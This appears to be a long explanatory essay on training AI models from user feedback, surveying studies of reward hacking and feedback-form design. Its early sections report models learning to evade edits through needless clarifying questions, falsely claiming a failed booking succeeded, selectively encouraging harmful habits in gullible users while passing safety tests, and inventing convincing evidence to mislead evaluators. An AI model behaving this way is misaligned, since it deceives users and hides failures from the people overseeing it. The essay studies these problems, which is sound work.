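A score of zero for doing nothing can be a deliberate choice, as it was for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. In Composer, the zero came from a gap in the data, and a programmer who has asked for work is worse off if the model doesn't do it.

Composer's second habit, which was harder to spot, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became a worse choice than editing. Without a change, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor was monitoring how often Composer edited code, so it noticed the decline and changed the reward function to stop it.

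Both habits are forms of evasion that models learned from negative feedback. If a reward penalises bad edits but not missing ones, a model can improve its score by attempting less.

Training led Meta's chatbot to ask fewer questions and Composer to ask more, but neither reward depended on whether the user needed the question. Meta's chatbot asked fewer because users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and a question would prolong it. Composer asked more because penalties applied to edits, and a question would postpone them.

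Cursor also reports gains in the A/B test of Composer 1.5. Waiting times fell by 10.3%, programmers kept more of the agent's edits, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. An agent that attempted only safe edits might also improve on the last two measures, so they are most informative alongside the edit rate. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor added short written hints at the exact point where the agent had gone wrong, according to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*.

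### Experiments on seeking approval

Companies change many things at once, so experiments are better for working out what approval alone can teach a model. The two most relevant experiments are from 2024 and used small models.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small Llama chat model with KTO, the method that works with single ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

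In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it hadn't tried to book anything.

A thumbs-down on the honest reply combines two complaints, "I don't have a ticket" and "You handled this badly". Only the first is fair, but training uses the rating as a measure of how good the reply was.

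Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from lying but made it more likely to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This kind of evasion is harder for a filter to detect than a fabrication.

In another experiment, a model was trained on feedback from simulated users in a therapy scenario, only 2% of whom were gullible and rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing general safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved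 the test scores, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. It shows what a model can learn from such ratings but doesn't measure how often real people give them. The result for the 2% matters most in practice because it suggests that a company can't rule out the problem by showing that most of its users rate sensibly.

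Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as evaluators, but not as the source of live feedback. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. The researchers tried three rewards.

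| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: people's judgements of which answers were right | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: users' votes between chatbots' answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged the trained model's work 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. People judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and ran slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

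When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The question-answering model already invented evidence before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one answer, the model cited made-up statistics, and an evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was right. Training can therefore make fabrication harder to detect without making it rarer.

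The figures may not carry over to current models, which are far more capable. These models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The time limits probably made the evaluators worse at the task, though many users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

### Flattery from earlier stages of training

Several 2026 studies examine whether feedback is the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of their training. Before a model learns from preferences, developers usually train it to imitate example answers. After this imitation stage, the models' scores on each of three flattery tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by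 an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The imitation stage had opposite effects on different kinds of flattery. On a test of personal advice, which counts undue validation and acceptance of the user's framing, the three models' scores rose from 41–53% to 74–84%. But all three became less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. A developer who used a single measure of flattery could have missed one of these changes.

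Evidence about the earlier stage, when models have only learned to predict text, is less consistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found flattery in such models, but that a later attempt didn't find it in OpenAI's.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame than users' preferences. The thumbs reward may still have contributed to the problem in GPT-4o, because their three models learned from prepared datasets rather than a live product's ratings, and OpenAI was changing a model that had already been through the earlier stages of training. Both findings could be true if models first learn the tendency by imitation and a badly balanced reward then strengthens it. But a company that removed every thumbs rating from its training would probably still have a model that flatters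 people.

### Problems that a reason would have prevented

Merged signals caused whatever part of the problem would have disappeared if every user had given an accurate reason for their reaction.

A heart could mean "good answer", "thank you" or "goodbye". If Meta's reward model had been able to distinguish these meanings, it probably would not have favoured the word "bye", and the farewells probably would have disappeared. Appropriate refusals scored low for a similar reason, since a missing heart could mean that the answer was bad, that it was correct but disappointing, or that the user never gives hearts. The simulated booking ratings would also have been harmless if users had said they were annoyed about the ticket, not the reply.

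Asking users for reasons would not have fixed Composer's broken tool calls. Cursor was mistakenly discarding those examples, so even a detailed comment on them could not have reached the training. For clarifying questions, Cursor's own reward function merged the necessary with the unnecessary, since the model could avoid a penalty by asking either kind. Programmers could have told the two apart, but Cursor fixed the problem by changing the reward instead of asking programmers.

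GPT-4o's case is the hardest to explain by the lack of reasons in user feedback. People often mistake flattery for a fair assessment, so many of those who gave a thumbs-up would probably have chosen "helpful" or "accurate" as their reason. Their immediate satisfaction with the answer is a better explanation. OpenAI's account of its main reward signal also suggests that weighting mattered, since users had presumably liked agreement before April too. Meta's three versions show the effect of weighting more directly, because all three used the same hearts and reward model, but the repetitive farewells appeared only at the highest weight. Lowering the weight limits the damage from a faulty signal but doesn't correct the signal.

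The first of Wen's three rewards came from people who judged only whether answers were right, with no time limit, so their ratings didn't mix accuracy with tone, length or anything else. Training on it still raised the approval of wrong answers by 24 percentage points. So a company could give each failure its own button and still teach its model to hide the failures that users can't detect.

### The case for training on users' reactions

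Supporters of this kind of training know about these problems and think it worthwhile anyway. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so conventional training serves the researchers' idea of a good answer rather than the users'. They also have some evidence that hearts reflect more than a passing mood. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and GPT-4o's flattering version also brought people back, so retention can't show that the answers were good.

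They also tested the objection that single ratings are much less informative than comparisons. They took a public set of preference pairs, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. So with enough data, using single ratings instead of comparisons reduces accuracy only slightly. But the ratings came from annotators, so the experiment doesn't show that users' ratings are equally reliable.

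Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that training on real use removes a source of error, because developers can simulate a computer much more easily than the person using it. They accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, but think it is also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object, turning each attempt into a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

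This argument is most convincing where users soon find out whether the work was good. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, but a tenant may not learn for months that a cited section of the housing act doesn't exist. Even in Cursor's case, the company discovered the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate, and the rewards it had derived from user feedback had been encouraging the model to ask them.

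OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as usually meaning that something went wrong. It also continuously trains GPT-5's router on when users switch models and which responses they prefer, along with measured correctness, which doesn't depend on what users notice.

Some developers are more cautious with user feedback. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes push notifications for videos. People click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, and the developers found that training the system to maximise clicks could lead it to invent such details. They postponed that training and used their reward model only to choose between notifications the system had already written. Choosing the highest-scoring notification still favours whatever features raise the score, as Shapira and colleagues show, but it doesn't train the system to produce more of them.

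## Complaint categories and how well they separate the failures

Before a developer can remedy each failure, someone has to sort the complaints into categories, which should correspond to different remedies. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code was forgetful and that their usage limits ran out too fast. Anthropic believes one bug caused both problems, so putting them in separate categories would have sent engineers looking for two faults. The category "lazy" is too broad, because it covers both short answers and refusals.

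People also have to apply the categories consistently. This can conflict with the first requirement, because the distinctions that matter most for the remedy are often the hardest to see. For example, two people reading the tenant's "Wrong, try again" may disagree about whether she meant the invented section or the missing yes-or-no answer.

A scheme also has to let users report several failures at once. The answer the tenant received had four. If she can choose only one reason and picks "inaccurate", the developer might take her silence about the answer's six-paragraph length as approval.

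Software teams have long had a similar problem with bug reports. The person who files a report describes what happened, and a developer later works out the cause. A report filed as a bug may turn out to be a request for a feature the program never had, so a count based on reporters' labels will include some of these requests. Users who pick a reason from a menu are likewise reporting what they saw, and their choice may not match the diagnosis.

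### Reason menus

The help pages for the main chatbots name few of the options in their feedback menus. As of July 2026, OpenAI told users who wanted to report a ChatGPT conversation to press thumbs-down, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern". As of April 2026, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* described choosing a reason as optional and gave "Offensive / Unsafe" as an example. Claude's form has a dropdown for the type of issue and a box for details, according to Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*. None of these pages explains where to report flattery, evasion or padding.

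The companies also give users different reasons for pressing thumbs-down. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google asks them to press it if they see a hallucination. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic tells them to press it if a response was "unhelpful", although the article is about wrong answers.

More is known about an older version of ChatGPT's form. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes its checkboxes in May 2023, which followed the "helpful, honest, and harmless" framework for AI behaviour. Fabrication fits under honesty, but evasion and verbosity fall under helpfulness, and flattery could go under either. A crude category can still be useful when it matches a remedy. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual answers to train reward models that made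 GPT-4 hallucinate less than GPT-3.5. OpenAI combined this feedback with other labelled comparisons, so it isn't clear how much the users contributed.

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy* reported that ChatGPT's menu later gained an option for laziness, and saw this as a sign that the company took the problem seriously. The option let users complain in a word they already used, but the word is ambiguous, so the data collected under it is ambiguous too.

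Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback forms of 32 products as of March 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate some of them. The evaluators found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". The researchers criticised "Being lazy" as unexplained and "overactive refusal" as jargon, but did not say which products used these labels. Some menus let users choose only one option.

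Frik and colleagues then tested their own form with 13 eBay users. The form accepted several reasons at once, but most testers thought they could pick only one or weren't sure. Those who picked several often chose overlapping ones, such as "Stereotyping or bias" and "Offensive or inappropriate". Testers doubted that they could judge whether something was a legal, copyright or privacy violation, so they had little confidence in those options. eBay funded this small study, and the testers were reacting to imagined problems with shopping tools. Real chatbot users might be more certain about what had annoyed them.

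Some menus separate the failures better. *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*, a help page for a business assistant, lists "Was inaccurate", "Was too vague or incomplete" and "Refused when it should have helped" separately. These options distinguish fabrication from evasion, and vague answers from refusals. But users often can't tell whether the model should have helped, just as the eBay testers doubted that they could judge legal violations. The list has no option for excessive length or flattery, although users might choose "Used the wrong tone" for some gushing answers.

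### Labels for written complaints

When users type complaints in their own words, someone still has to classify them. For the WildFeedback dataset, Shi and colleagues let GPT-4 give a message several labels at once. The nine labels for dissatisfaction describe different kinds of things. "Factual error" and "insufficient detail" describe what was wrong with the answer. "Revision" describes what the user did, which was to ask for a new version or repeat a question, and "negative feedback" describes the user's annoyance.

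Human experts applied the same labels to a sample of 50 conversations. "Revision" accounted for 50% of the dissatisfaction labels they gave and "negative feedback" for 10%, so about 60% of the labels didn't identify a fault, though a message could also have a second label that did. "Factual error" made up 19% and "style" 7%.

The labels serve the four failures unevenly:

- Fabrication fits under "factual error", provided the user has noticed it.
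- Verbosity fits under "style", which covers any mismatch with the user's preferred style, including "short vs long". A complaint that an answer was too long therefore gets the same label as a complaint that it was too short.
- Evasion is spread across "ignored", "insufficient detail" and "unrealistic expectation". The last of these is for users who won't accept the model's limitations. If a model wrongly says that it can't discuss housing law and the tenant insists that it can, a coder who believes the model will record its failure as her mistake.
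- Flattery has no label. A user who objects to gushing might get "style", and one who objects to empty agreement might get "negative feedback". A user who enjoys the flattery and replies "excellent" gets "praise", which was the most common label for satisfaction.

Usable complaints were also rare. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, or 9%. Those conversations make up about 1.4% of the million in the original collection, most of which had only one turn and therefore no follow-up for GPT-4 to classify.

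GPT-4 also missed many complaints, finding only 48% of the messages in the sample that the experts judged dissatisfied. When it did mark a message as dissatisfied, the experts agreed 83% of the time. These rates may not hold for the full dataset, because the sample contained far more complaints than usual. Together with GPT-4's overall accuracy of 82%, the rates imply that it marked about 17% of the sample as dissatisfied, compared with 4% of the full dataset.

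The experts agreed moderately on whether a message expressed dissatisfaction (kappa = 0.54). Shi and colleagues don't report agreement on the individual labels, so there is no evidence that two coders would make the same choice between "ignored" and "insufficient detail".

### Sorting follow-ups by what the user does

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, chose categories that coders could apply from the text alone, without much interpretation. The categories describe what the user does in a follow-up, not what went wrong. One author read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback.

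| What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Gives positive feedback | 9 |

A second coder read 68 of these conversations. The two coders agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.65), and when both found feedback in a message, they chose the same category 79% of the time. If both used the categories in the proportions above, they would have agreed about 25% of the time by chance, so 79% is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.72. This figure probably comes from only about 30 cases, but it shows better agreement than the experts reached on WildFeedback's simpler choice between dissatisfied and not.

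The trade-off for this reliability is that the categories give almost no information about how to fix the failure. Someone may rephrase a question because the model misread it, evaded it or answered it wrongly. In their study of students, Ammari and colleagues use a similar category for messages that correct a misunderstanding. It includes both "no i mean without using boolean", about a constraint on a program, and a request to cut about 300 words from an essay.

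Separating errors with a correction from those without one is more useful because it shows which complaints include a reason. Only 18 of the 92 negative cases came with a correction. A developer with limited time could start with those.

Even a correction may not point to a fault in the model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This counts as a correction, but the model shouldn't be trained to give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers therefore used a model to judge whether each complaint should change the answer for all future users, and it labeled 47.9% as complaints that should. A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of these judgments, but had also seen the model's reasoning, which may have made the reviewer more likely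 to agree.

They also measured how well a model and human annotators agreed on whether a revised answer had dealt with a complaint. The kappa was 0.81 when the researchers had planted the error themselves, but 0.24 for complaints from real conversations. A real complaint may not make clear what the user wanted, and then people can disagree about whether the revised answer fixed the problem.

This scheme has no category for users who ignore an error and carry on. The list the researchers adapted had one, but they dropped it because a coder can recognise such a case only if someone has already marked the error. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, other researchers had marked 48 errors, and users gave feedback only 11 times. Unless some of that feedback covered several errors at once, at least three-quarters of the errors received none.

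Automatic coding was much less reliable. A language model flagged 134 cases in the same 223 conversations, but only 58 were real, and it put only 38 of those in the right category. It never used the category for users pointing out an error without correcting it, so it missed or misfiled every plain "that's wrong." The method produced 173,859 examples from a million conversations. If 43% of them were real, as in the test, about 75,000 would be real examples.

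These examples came from about 34% of the conversations that were long enough to contain feedback, compared with the 9% in which GPT-4 found dissatisfaction for WildFeedback. The two studies used different conversations, coding models and definitions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, count a request for clarification as feedback even when the answer was mostly right. Estimates of how often users complain therefore depend heavily on what counts as a complaint.

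A developer can also record the user's action and the model's fault separately. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) did this for a mental health chatbot. One model labelled what the user was doing in each message, with several labels allowed, and another identified the chatbot's faults and the messages in which they occurred. People then checked 100 sessions for flagged faults they disagreed with and for faults the model had missed. Checking for missed faults is useful because a model that flags only the obvious cases can score well on agreement.

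### Five complaints under two schemes

Suppose five tenants receive the same answer about the broken boiler and each sends a follow-up. The table classifies their messages under both schemes, using the published definitions.

| Follow-up | Failure | WildFeedback | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That act has no section 40B" | Fabrication | Factual error | Error, with correction |
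| "Stop telling me what I want to hear" | Flattery | Negative feedback | Error, without correction |
| "So can I stop paying or not?" | Evasion | Ignored; revision | Repeats or rephrases |
| "Too long, I wanted two sentences" | Verbosity | Style; revision | Error, with correction |
| "Wrong, try again" | Unknown | Negative feedback; revision | Error, without correction |

With the labels from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the developer can't tell the complaint about the invented section from the one about length. The complaint about flattery shares a category with "Wrong, try again", even though only the flattery complaint gives a reason. Evasion is alone in its category here only because no other user rephrased the question.

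WildFeedback's labels separate fabrication, evasion and verbosity, but the complaint about flattery gets a label that records only the user's annoyance. The labels also depend more on the coder's judgement. Another coder could reasonably label the third message "insufficient detail", which would suggest that the tenant wanted a longer answer, when she wanted one word.

Under either scheme, a coder cannot tell from "Wrong, try again" why the user complained. A careful coder would mark the failure as unknown, but a scheme without that option encourages guessing. "Factual error" would be a natural guess because people often use "wrong" to mean false, and the count of fabrications would then include complaints about other faults.

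### Scoring each quality separately

Annotators can avoid choosing between categories by scoring every answer on several qualities. Frik and colleagues describe one large example, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave structured feedback on more than 8,000 conversations with 21 models. The qualities included factuality, fluency, safety, creativity and helpfulness. An answer that is both false and unhelpful can get a low score on both scales. But none of these scales measures flattery specifically, and a low helpfulness score could mean that the answer was evasive or padded.

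Separate scales also work only if people score each one independently. In the halo effect, an overall impression, or one obvious quality, influences the scores for everything else. A tenant irritated by a six-paragraph answer might mark it down for accuracy without checking any of it.

Correlated scores don't prove that annotators let one quality affect their score for another, because bad answers often have several faults at once. A better test is to change one quality and hold the others constant. Suppose annotators give an answer 3.2 out of 5 for accuracy, and give a padded version with the same facts 2.6. The accuracy hasn't changed, so the padding must have lowered the score. Edited pairs like those Bharadwaj and colleagues made to study reward models would suit this test.

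Making an answer longer can also raise its accuracy score, since extra length made answers more believable in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. A long answer might therefore score badly for length but better for accuracy than it deserves.

A second rating scale may also add little. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, when the system never refused, satisfaction ratings differed between true and false answers almost as much as accuracy ratings did. This may be because people like accurate answers, or because they assume that answers they like are accurate. The accuracy scale became much more informative when there were refusals to compare.

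The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Fabrication | Flattery | Evasion | Verbosity | Several at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT form, May 2023 | Honest | No clear place | Helpful | Helpful | Yes |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini menus, per 2026 help pages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ask AI menu | Inaccurate | None, or wrong tone | Refused; too vague | None | Yes |
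| PRISM scores | Factuality | None | Helpfulness | Helpfulness | Yes |
| WildFeedback labels | Factual error | None | Ignored; insufficient detail; unrealistic expectation | Style | Yes |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Any negative category | Any negative category | Any negative category | Any negative category | One per comment |

Flattery is the clearest gap, though a label for it would help only with users who notice the flattery.

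### Can categories be too fine?

More categories can make the data look more precise than it is. Suppose 900 complaints are about fabrication and 100 are about flattery, and coders classify 90% of each correctly. They will put 90 flattery complaints and 90 fabrication complaints in the flattery category, for a total of 180, nearly twice the true number. Training on all 180 as flattery could teach the model to change its tone when it should have checked its facts.

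The counts could still show a trend. If the next 1,000 complaints include 200 about flattery, the same coders will report 260. The true number has doubled and the reported number has risen by only 44%, but both have gone up. A category can therefore be reliable enough for monitoring a product but too unreliable for choosing training examples.

There is some evidence that finer feedback can backfire in training too. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of image-generation models, found that in some settings detailed feedback produced worse models than coarse feedback for the same budget. In controlled settings where the relevant attributes were known, detailed feedback could be more helpful. The result may not carry over to text, but budgets limit text feedback as well, since a company that pays annotators to answer five questions about each response can afford to have fewer responses rated.

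Other evidence favours detailed feedback. Frik and colleagues cite a 2023 chatbot experiment that compared good-or-bad ratings, written comments and multiple-choice reasons for a failure. Feedback about a particular part of the system worked better than feedback on the overall answer, and combining types of feedback worked best.

The right number of categories depends on what the developer can do with them. Frik and colleagues recommend merging their three options for biased, offensive and harmful content into two, because testers tended to select them together. This makes sense if the same team would handle the complaints in the same way. Fabrication and needless refusal should stay separate even if users often confused them, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. The developer would need to find out which one occurred, and might have to do so without relying on the label the user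 chose.

Labels also need to be much more reliable when a company trains on them directly than when engineers investigate the reports, as they did with Codex's four-option menu.

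## Ways of asking that recover the distinctions

Sorting complaints into categories only organizes what users have already said. To learn more, a developer has to ask better questions, which helps with faults users can see, or give users new information before they answer, which helps with faults they would otherwise miss.

### What people can explain

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about chatbot conversations that had gone wrong. Ten described the chatbot losing track of the task. The researchers attribute complaints about made-up content to five interviewees, unwarranted agreement to eight, and polite "fluff" to three, but they don't attribute all three complaints to any one person. The interviews therefore show that some people can describe each fault without a list to choose from, but they don't show that most people can tell all the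 faults apart.

Interviewees found it easier to notice a fault than to explain it. Some said they knew what they wanted but couldn't get it across to the model, or that they struggled to explain why an answer was wrong. Many just repeated the request, started a new chat or fixed the work themselves. Several of those with little experience of complex tasks hadn't known they could give feedback.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage in green or red and comment on it, compare two versions of an answer, or ask the model to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. Users could also open a side conversation in which the model asked questions to clarify a vague complaint. Twenty people each did one writing task, such as a fellowship application, with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

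| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity was not statistically significant. People still wrote things like "Need one more version", even though they felt the tools had helped them express themselves.

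The feedback did become more specific, but partly because attaching a comment to a highlighted sentence automatically shows where the problem is. Some of the extra length may be the highlighted text, which the system added to the message. The trial tested all the tools together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The tools took effort to use, and nine of the 20 participants felt they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback. Participants rated their productivity almost the same with both interfaces (3.65 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.63 with ChatGPT), and rated the quality of the result only slightly higher with FeedbackGPT. Someone who works harder on feedback and sees little benefit may soon stop giving it.

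The trial measured how well people expressed their feedback, not how many faults they caught. About half of the model's responses under either interface contained unverifiable material.

### Separate questions for accuracy and satisfaction

The easiest change is to ask for two ratings instead of one, as Nahar and colleagues did when they compared false answers with refusals. The second question requires one more tap from the user and stops "this is false" and "this disappointed me" from producing the same label.

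An accuracy rating still records only what the user believes, so the form needs a "can't tell" option. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much suspicion otherwise goes unrecorded. Its 180 participants each saw three responses with advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or earbuds, and two of the three broke a requirement displayed on the same screen. Participants could select paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request. Afterwards, the researchers pointed out each mistake and asked whether the participant had noticed it.

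When participants said they had noticed the mistake, they had named it in their request 72% of the time. When they said they had only suspected a problem, they had named it at most 4% of the time and accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time. Hindsight may have led some to claim a suspicion they never had. But if even some of the reported suspicions were real, the developer could use "can't tell" responses to find answers worth checking. The developer should not count these responses as votes for or against the answers.

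### Marking the faulty passage

A user who marks a sentence shows the developer where to look, even if she can't name the fault. This helps most when she calls the fault by the wrong name. If the tenant calls the whole answer "lazy" but marks the section number, the developer knows to check that number.

An early experiment turned such marks directly into training. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had paid workers mark three types of error in short answers to factual questions:

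- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded for each part of a sentence;
- false or unverifiable statements, recorded for each sentence;
- missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole.

The workers agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained an error, but rarely on exactly where the error began and ended. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three types of error, then added the scores using weights they chose.

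For comparison, they also trained a model on the same workers' overall preferences. This training reduced false statements but increased irrelevant and repetitive text. The model trained on marked errors did better on all three types of error. Workers preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, with the rest tied.

Separate scores also made the trade-offs visible. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factual reward model classified as sound fell from 86% to 76%. Developers who see both effects can choose how to balance them, whereas a single reward would build in a balance they couldn't see.

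Wu and colleagues report that marking takes no longer than comparing, at about six minutes per question, but in that time a worker could compare four answers or mark up only one. Workers also didn't check the facts in passages they had already marked as irrelevant, so a passage that was both irrelevant and false was recorded only as irrelevant.

The workers had reference passages to check each answer against, and the tenant has none. Ordinary users' marks are also harder to interpret. Among Zheng's participants who received advice without any preliminary questions, people asked for changes to 43% of the faulty paragraphs and 19% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one of three paragraphs is faulty, the share of marks that fall on it is

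0.43 / (0.43 + 2 × 0.19) = 0.53

or only about half. Many of the other requests concerned personal preferences, and the researchers had to read them to find out. A mark therefore works best with a reason attached.

Some faults don't appear in the text, so users can't highlight them. The tenant can highlight a compliment, but not the missing "no" or the fact that the model would have given the opposite verdict to someone with the opposite opinion.

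### A short follow-up question

After a thumbs-down, a product could show one question, such as "Was something false, or did you not get an answer?" A user offered only two causes may pick one even if neither is right. Adding the options "something else" and "not sure" reduces that risk.

The value of the reply depends on how much it adds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve those answers with different amounts of help.

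| What the model was told | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even the one-word feedback "wrong" helped. Naming the problem added a few points, and explaining the solution added many more for the smaller model. But few users can explain the solution, and the simulated users here were always right, whereas real users sometimes make mistakes.

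The models were also revising answers rather than being trained, and the evidence that the wording of complaints helps in training is less settled. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses the content of users' objections to generate better answers for training. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a reward model in that study scored answers regenerated without the feedback higher. They suspect that the automatic scoring was at fault, since their own automated judge often missed genuine corrections.

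Asking questions can also change the judgement a developer wants to measure. Half of Zheng and colleagues' participants answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before receiving the advice. They felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other half, but they spent less time reading the advice (55 seconds versus 81) and accepted more of the faulty responses unchanged (52% versus 39%).

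People accepted flawed responses more often when the mistake concerned something the chatbot had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%). Being asked about a subject may have made them assume the chatbot had handled it properly.

The experiment asked these questions before the answer, so it doesn't show that a question after a complaint would make users less careful. It is still a reason to collect any judgement of accuracy before the chatbot starts a friendly exchange about the problem. It also means that higher satisfaction after clarifying questions doesn't prove the answers are better.

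### Answers that differ in one respect

In an ordinary comparison, the tenant might prefer a short, blunt answer to a long, gushing one for any of several reasons. If the two answers differ only in an opening compliment, nothing else in the text can explain her choice. This removes the guesswork about causes, which neither a reason menu nor a comment can do reliably.

The method takes a lot of work because someone has to write the variants, and four faults need at least four pairs. Edits also tend to change more than one thing. Cutting a compliment makes the answer shorter, so the developer may need to replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length.

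It also can't show whether a preference is well founded. Suppose one version cites the invented section and the other admits that the model found no such law. The tenant may well choose the invented citation because it looks authoritative. The developer would then know what she liked, but training on her choice would teach the model to fabricate.

Bharadwaj's edited pairs, made to test reward models, could be adapted for this purpose, but the studies here don't test such pairs for collecting users' feedback. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related design that makes the differences between existing answers easier to see. It splits two long answers into single claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar ones. In a trial with 160 people, this raised the accuracy of their choices by about 5%, and by 6.4% when they were unsure, but each comparison took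 18 seconds longer.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with an existing set of human preferences, so the result doesn't show that people became better at spotting false claims. The researchers also say the design doesn't suit judgements of tone or style. It would probably be more useful for finding a missing answer than for judging flattery.

Isolating a difference may help automated judges a great deal. Don-Yehiya's judge, a Gemini model, preferred an original answer to a version with one planted error 97% to 99% of the time. When it compared two complete revisions by the stronger model, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose the right one just 55% of the time. The second set was harder by design, because it included only errors that the stronger model had failed to fix without help. But long answers with many small differences are difficult for people too. The researchers dropped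 a plan to have annotators judge these pairs because they found it too hard to keep track of the details.

### Checking sources before rating

The product could show the tenant the text of the act before asking her whether the answer is accurate. She might then notice a fabrication that she would otherwise have missed.

It is difficult to get people to check sources. In Zheng's main experiment, every paragraph had a badge that opened its sources. Participants opened the sources for at least one paragraph in 46% of responses when the chatbot had asked no questions first, and in 37% when it had. In a pilot, 21 people each saw one response that contradicted its source and one that broke a stated requirement. Six caught the broken requirement and one caught the contradiction.

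*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested answers with an explanation, sources, both or neither. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, explanations can make people rely more on an answer, while sources can help them reject a wrong one. A developer who wants better accuracy ratings should therefore add sources before more explanation.

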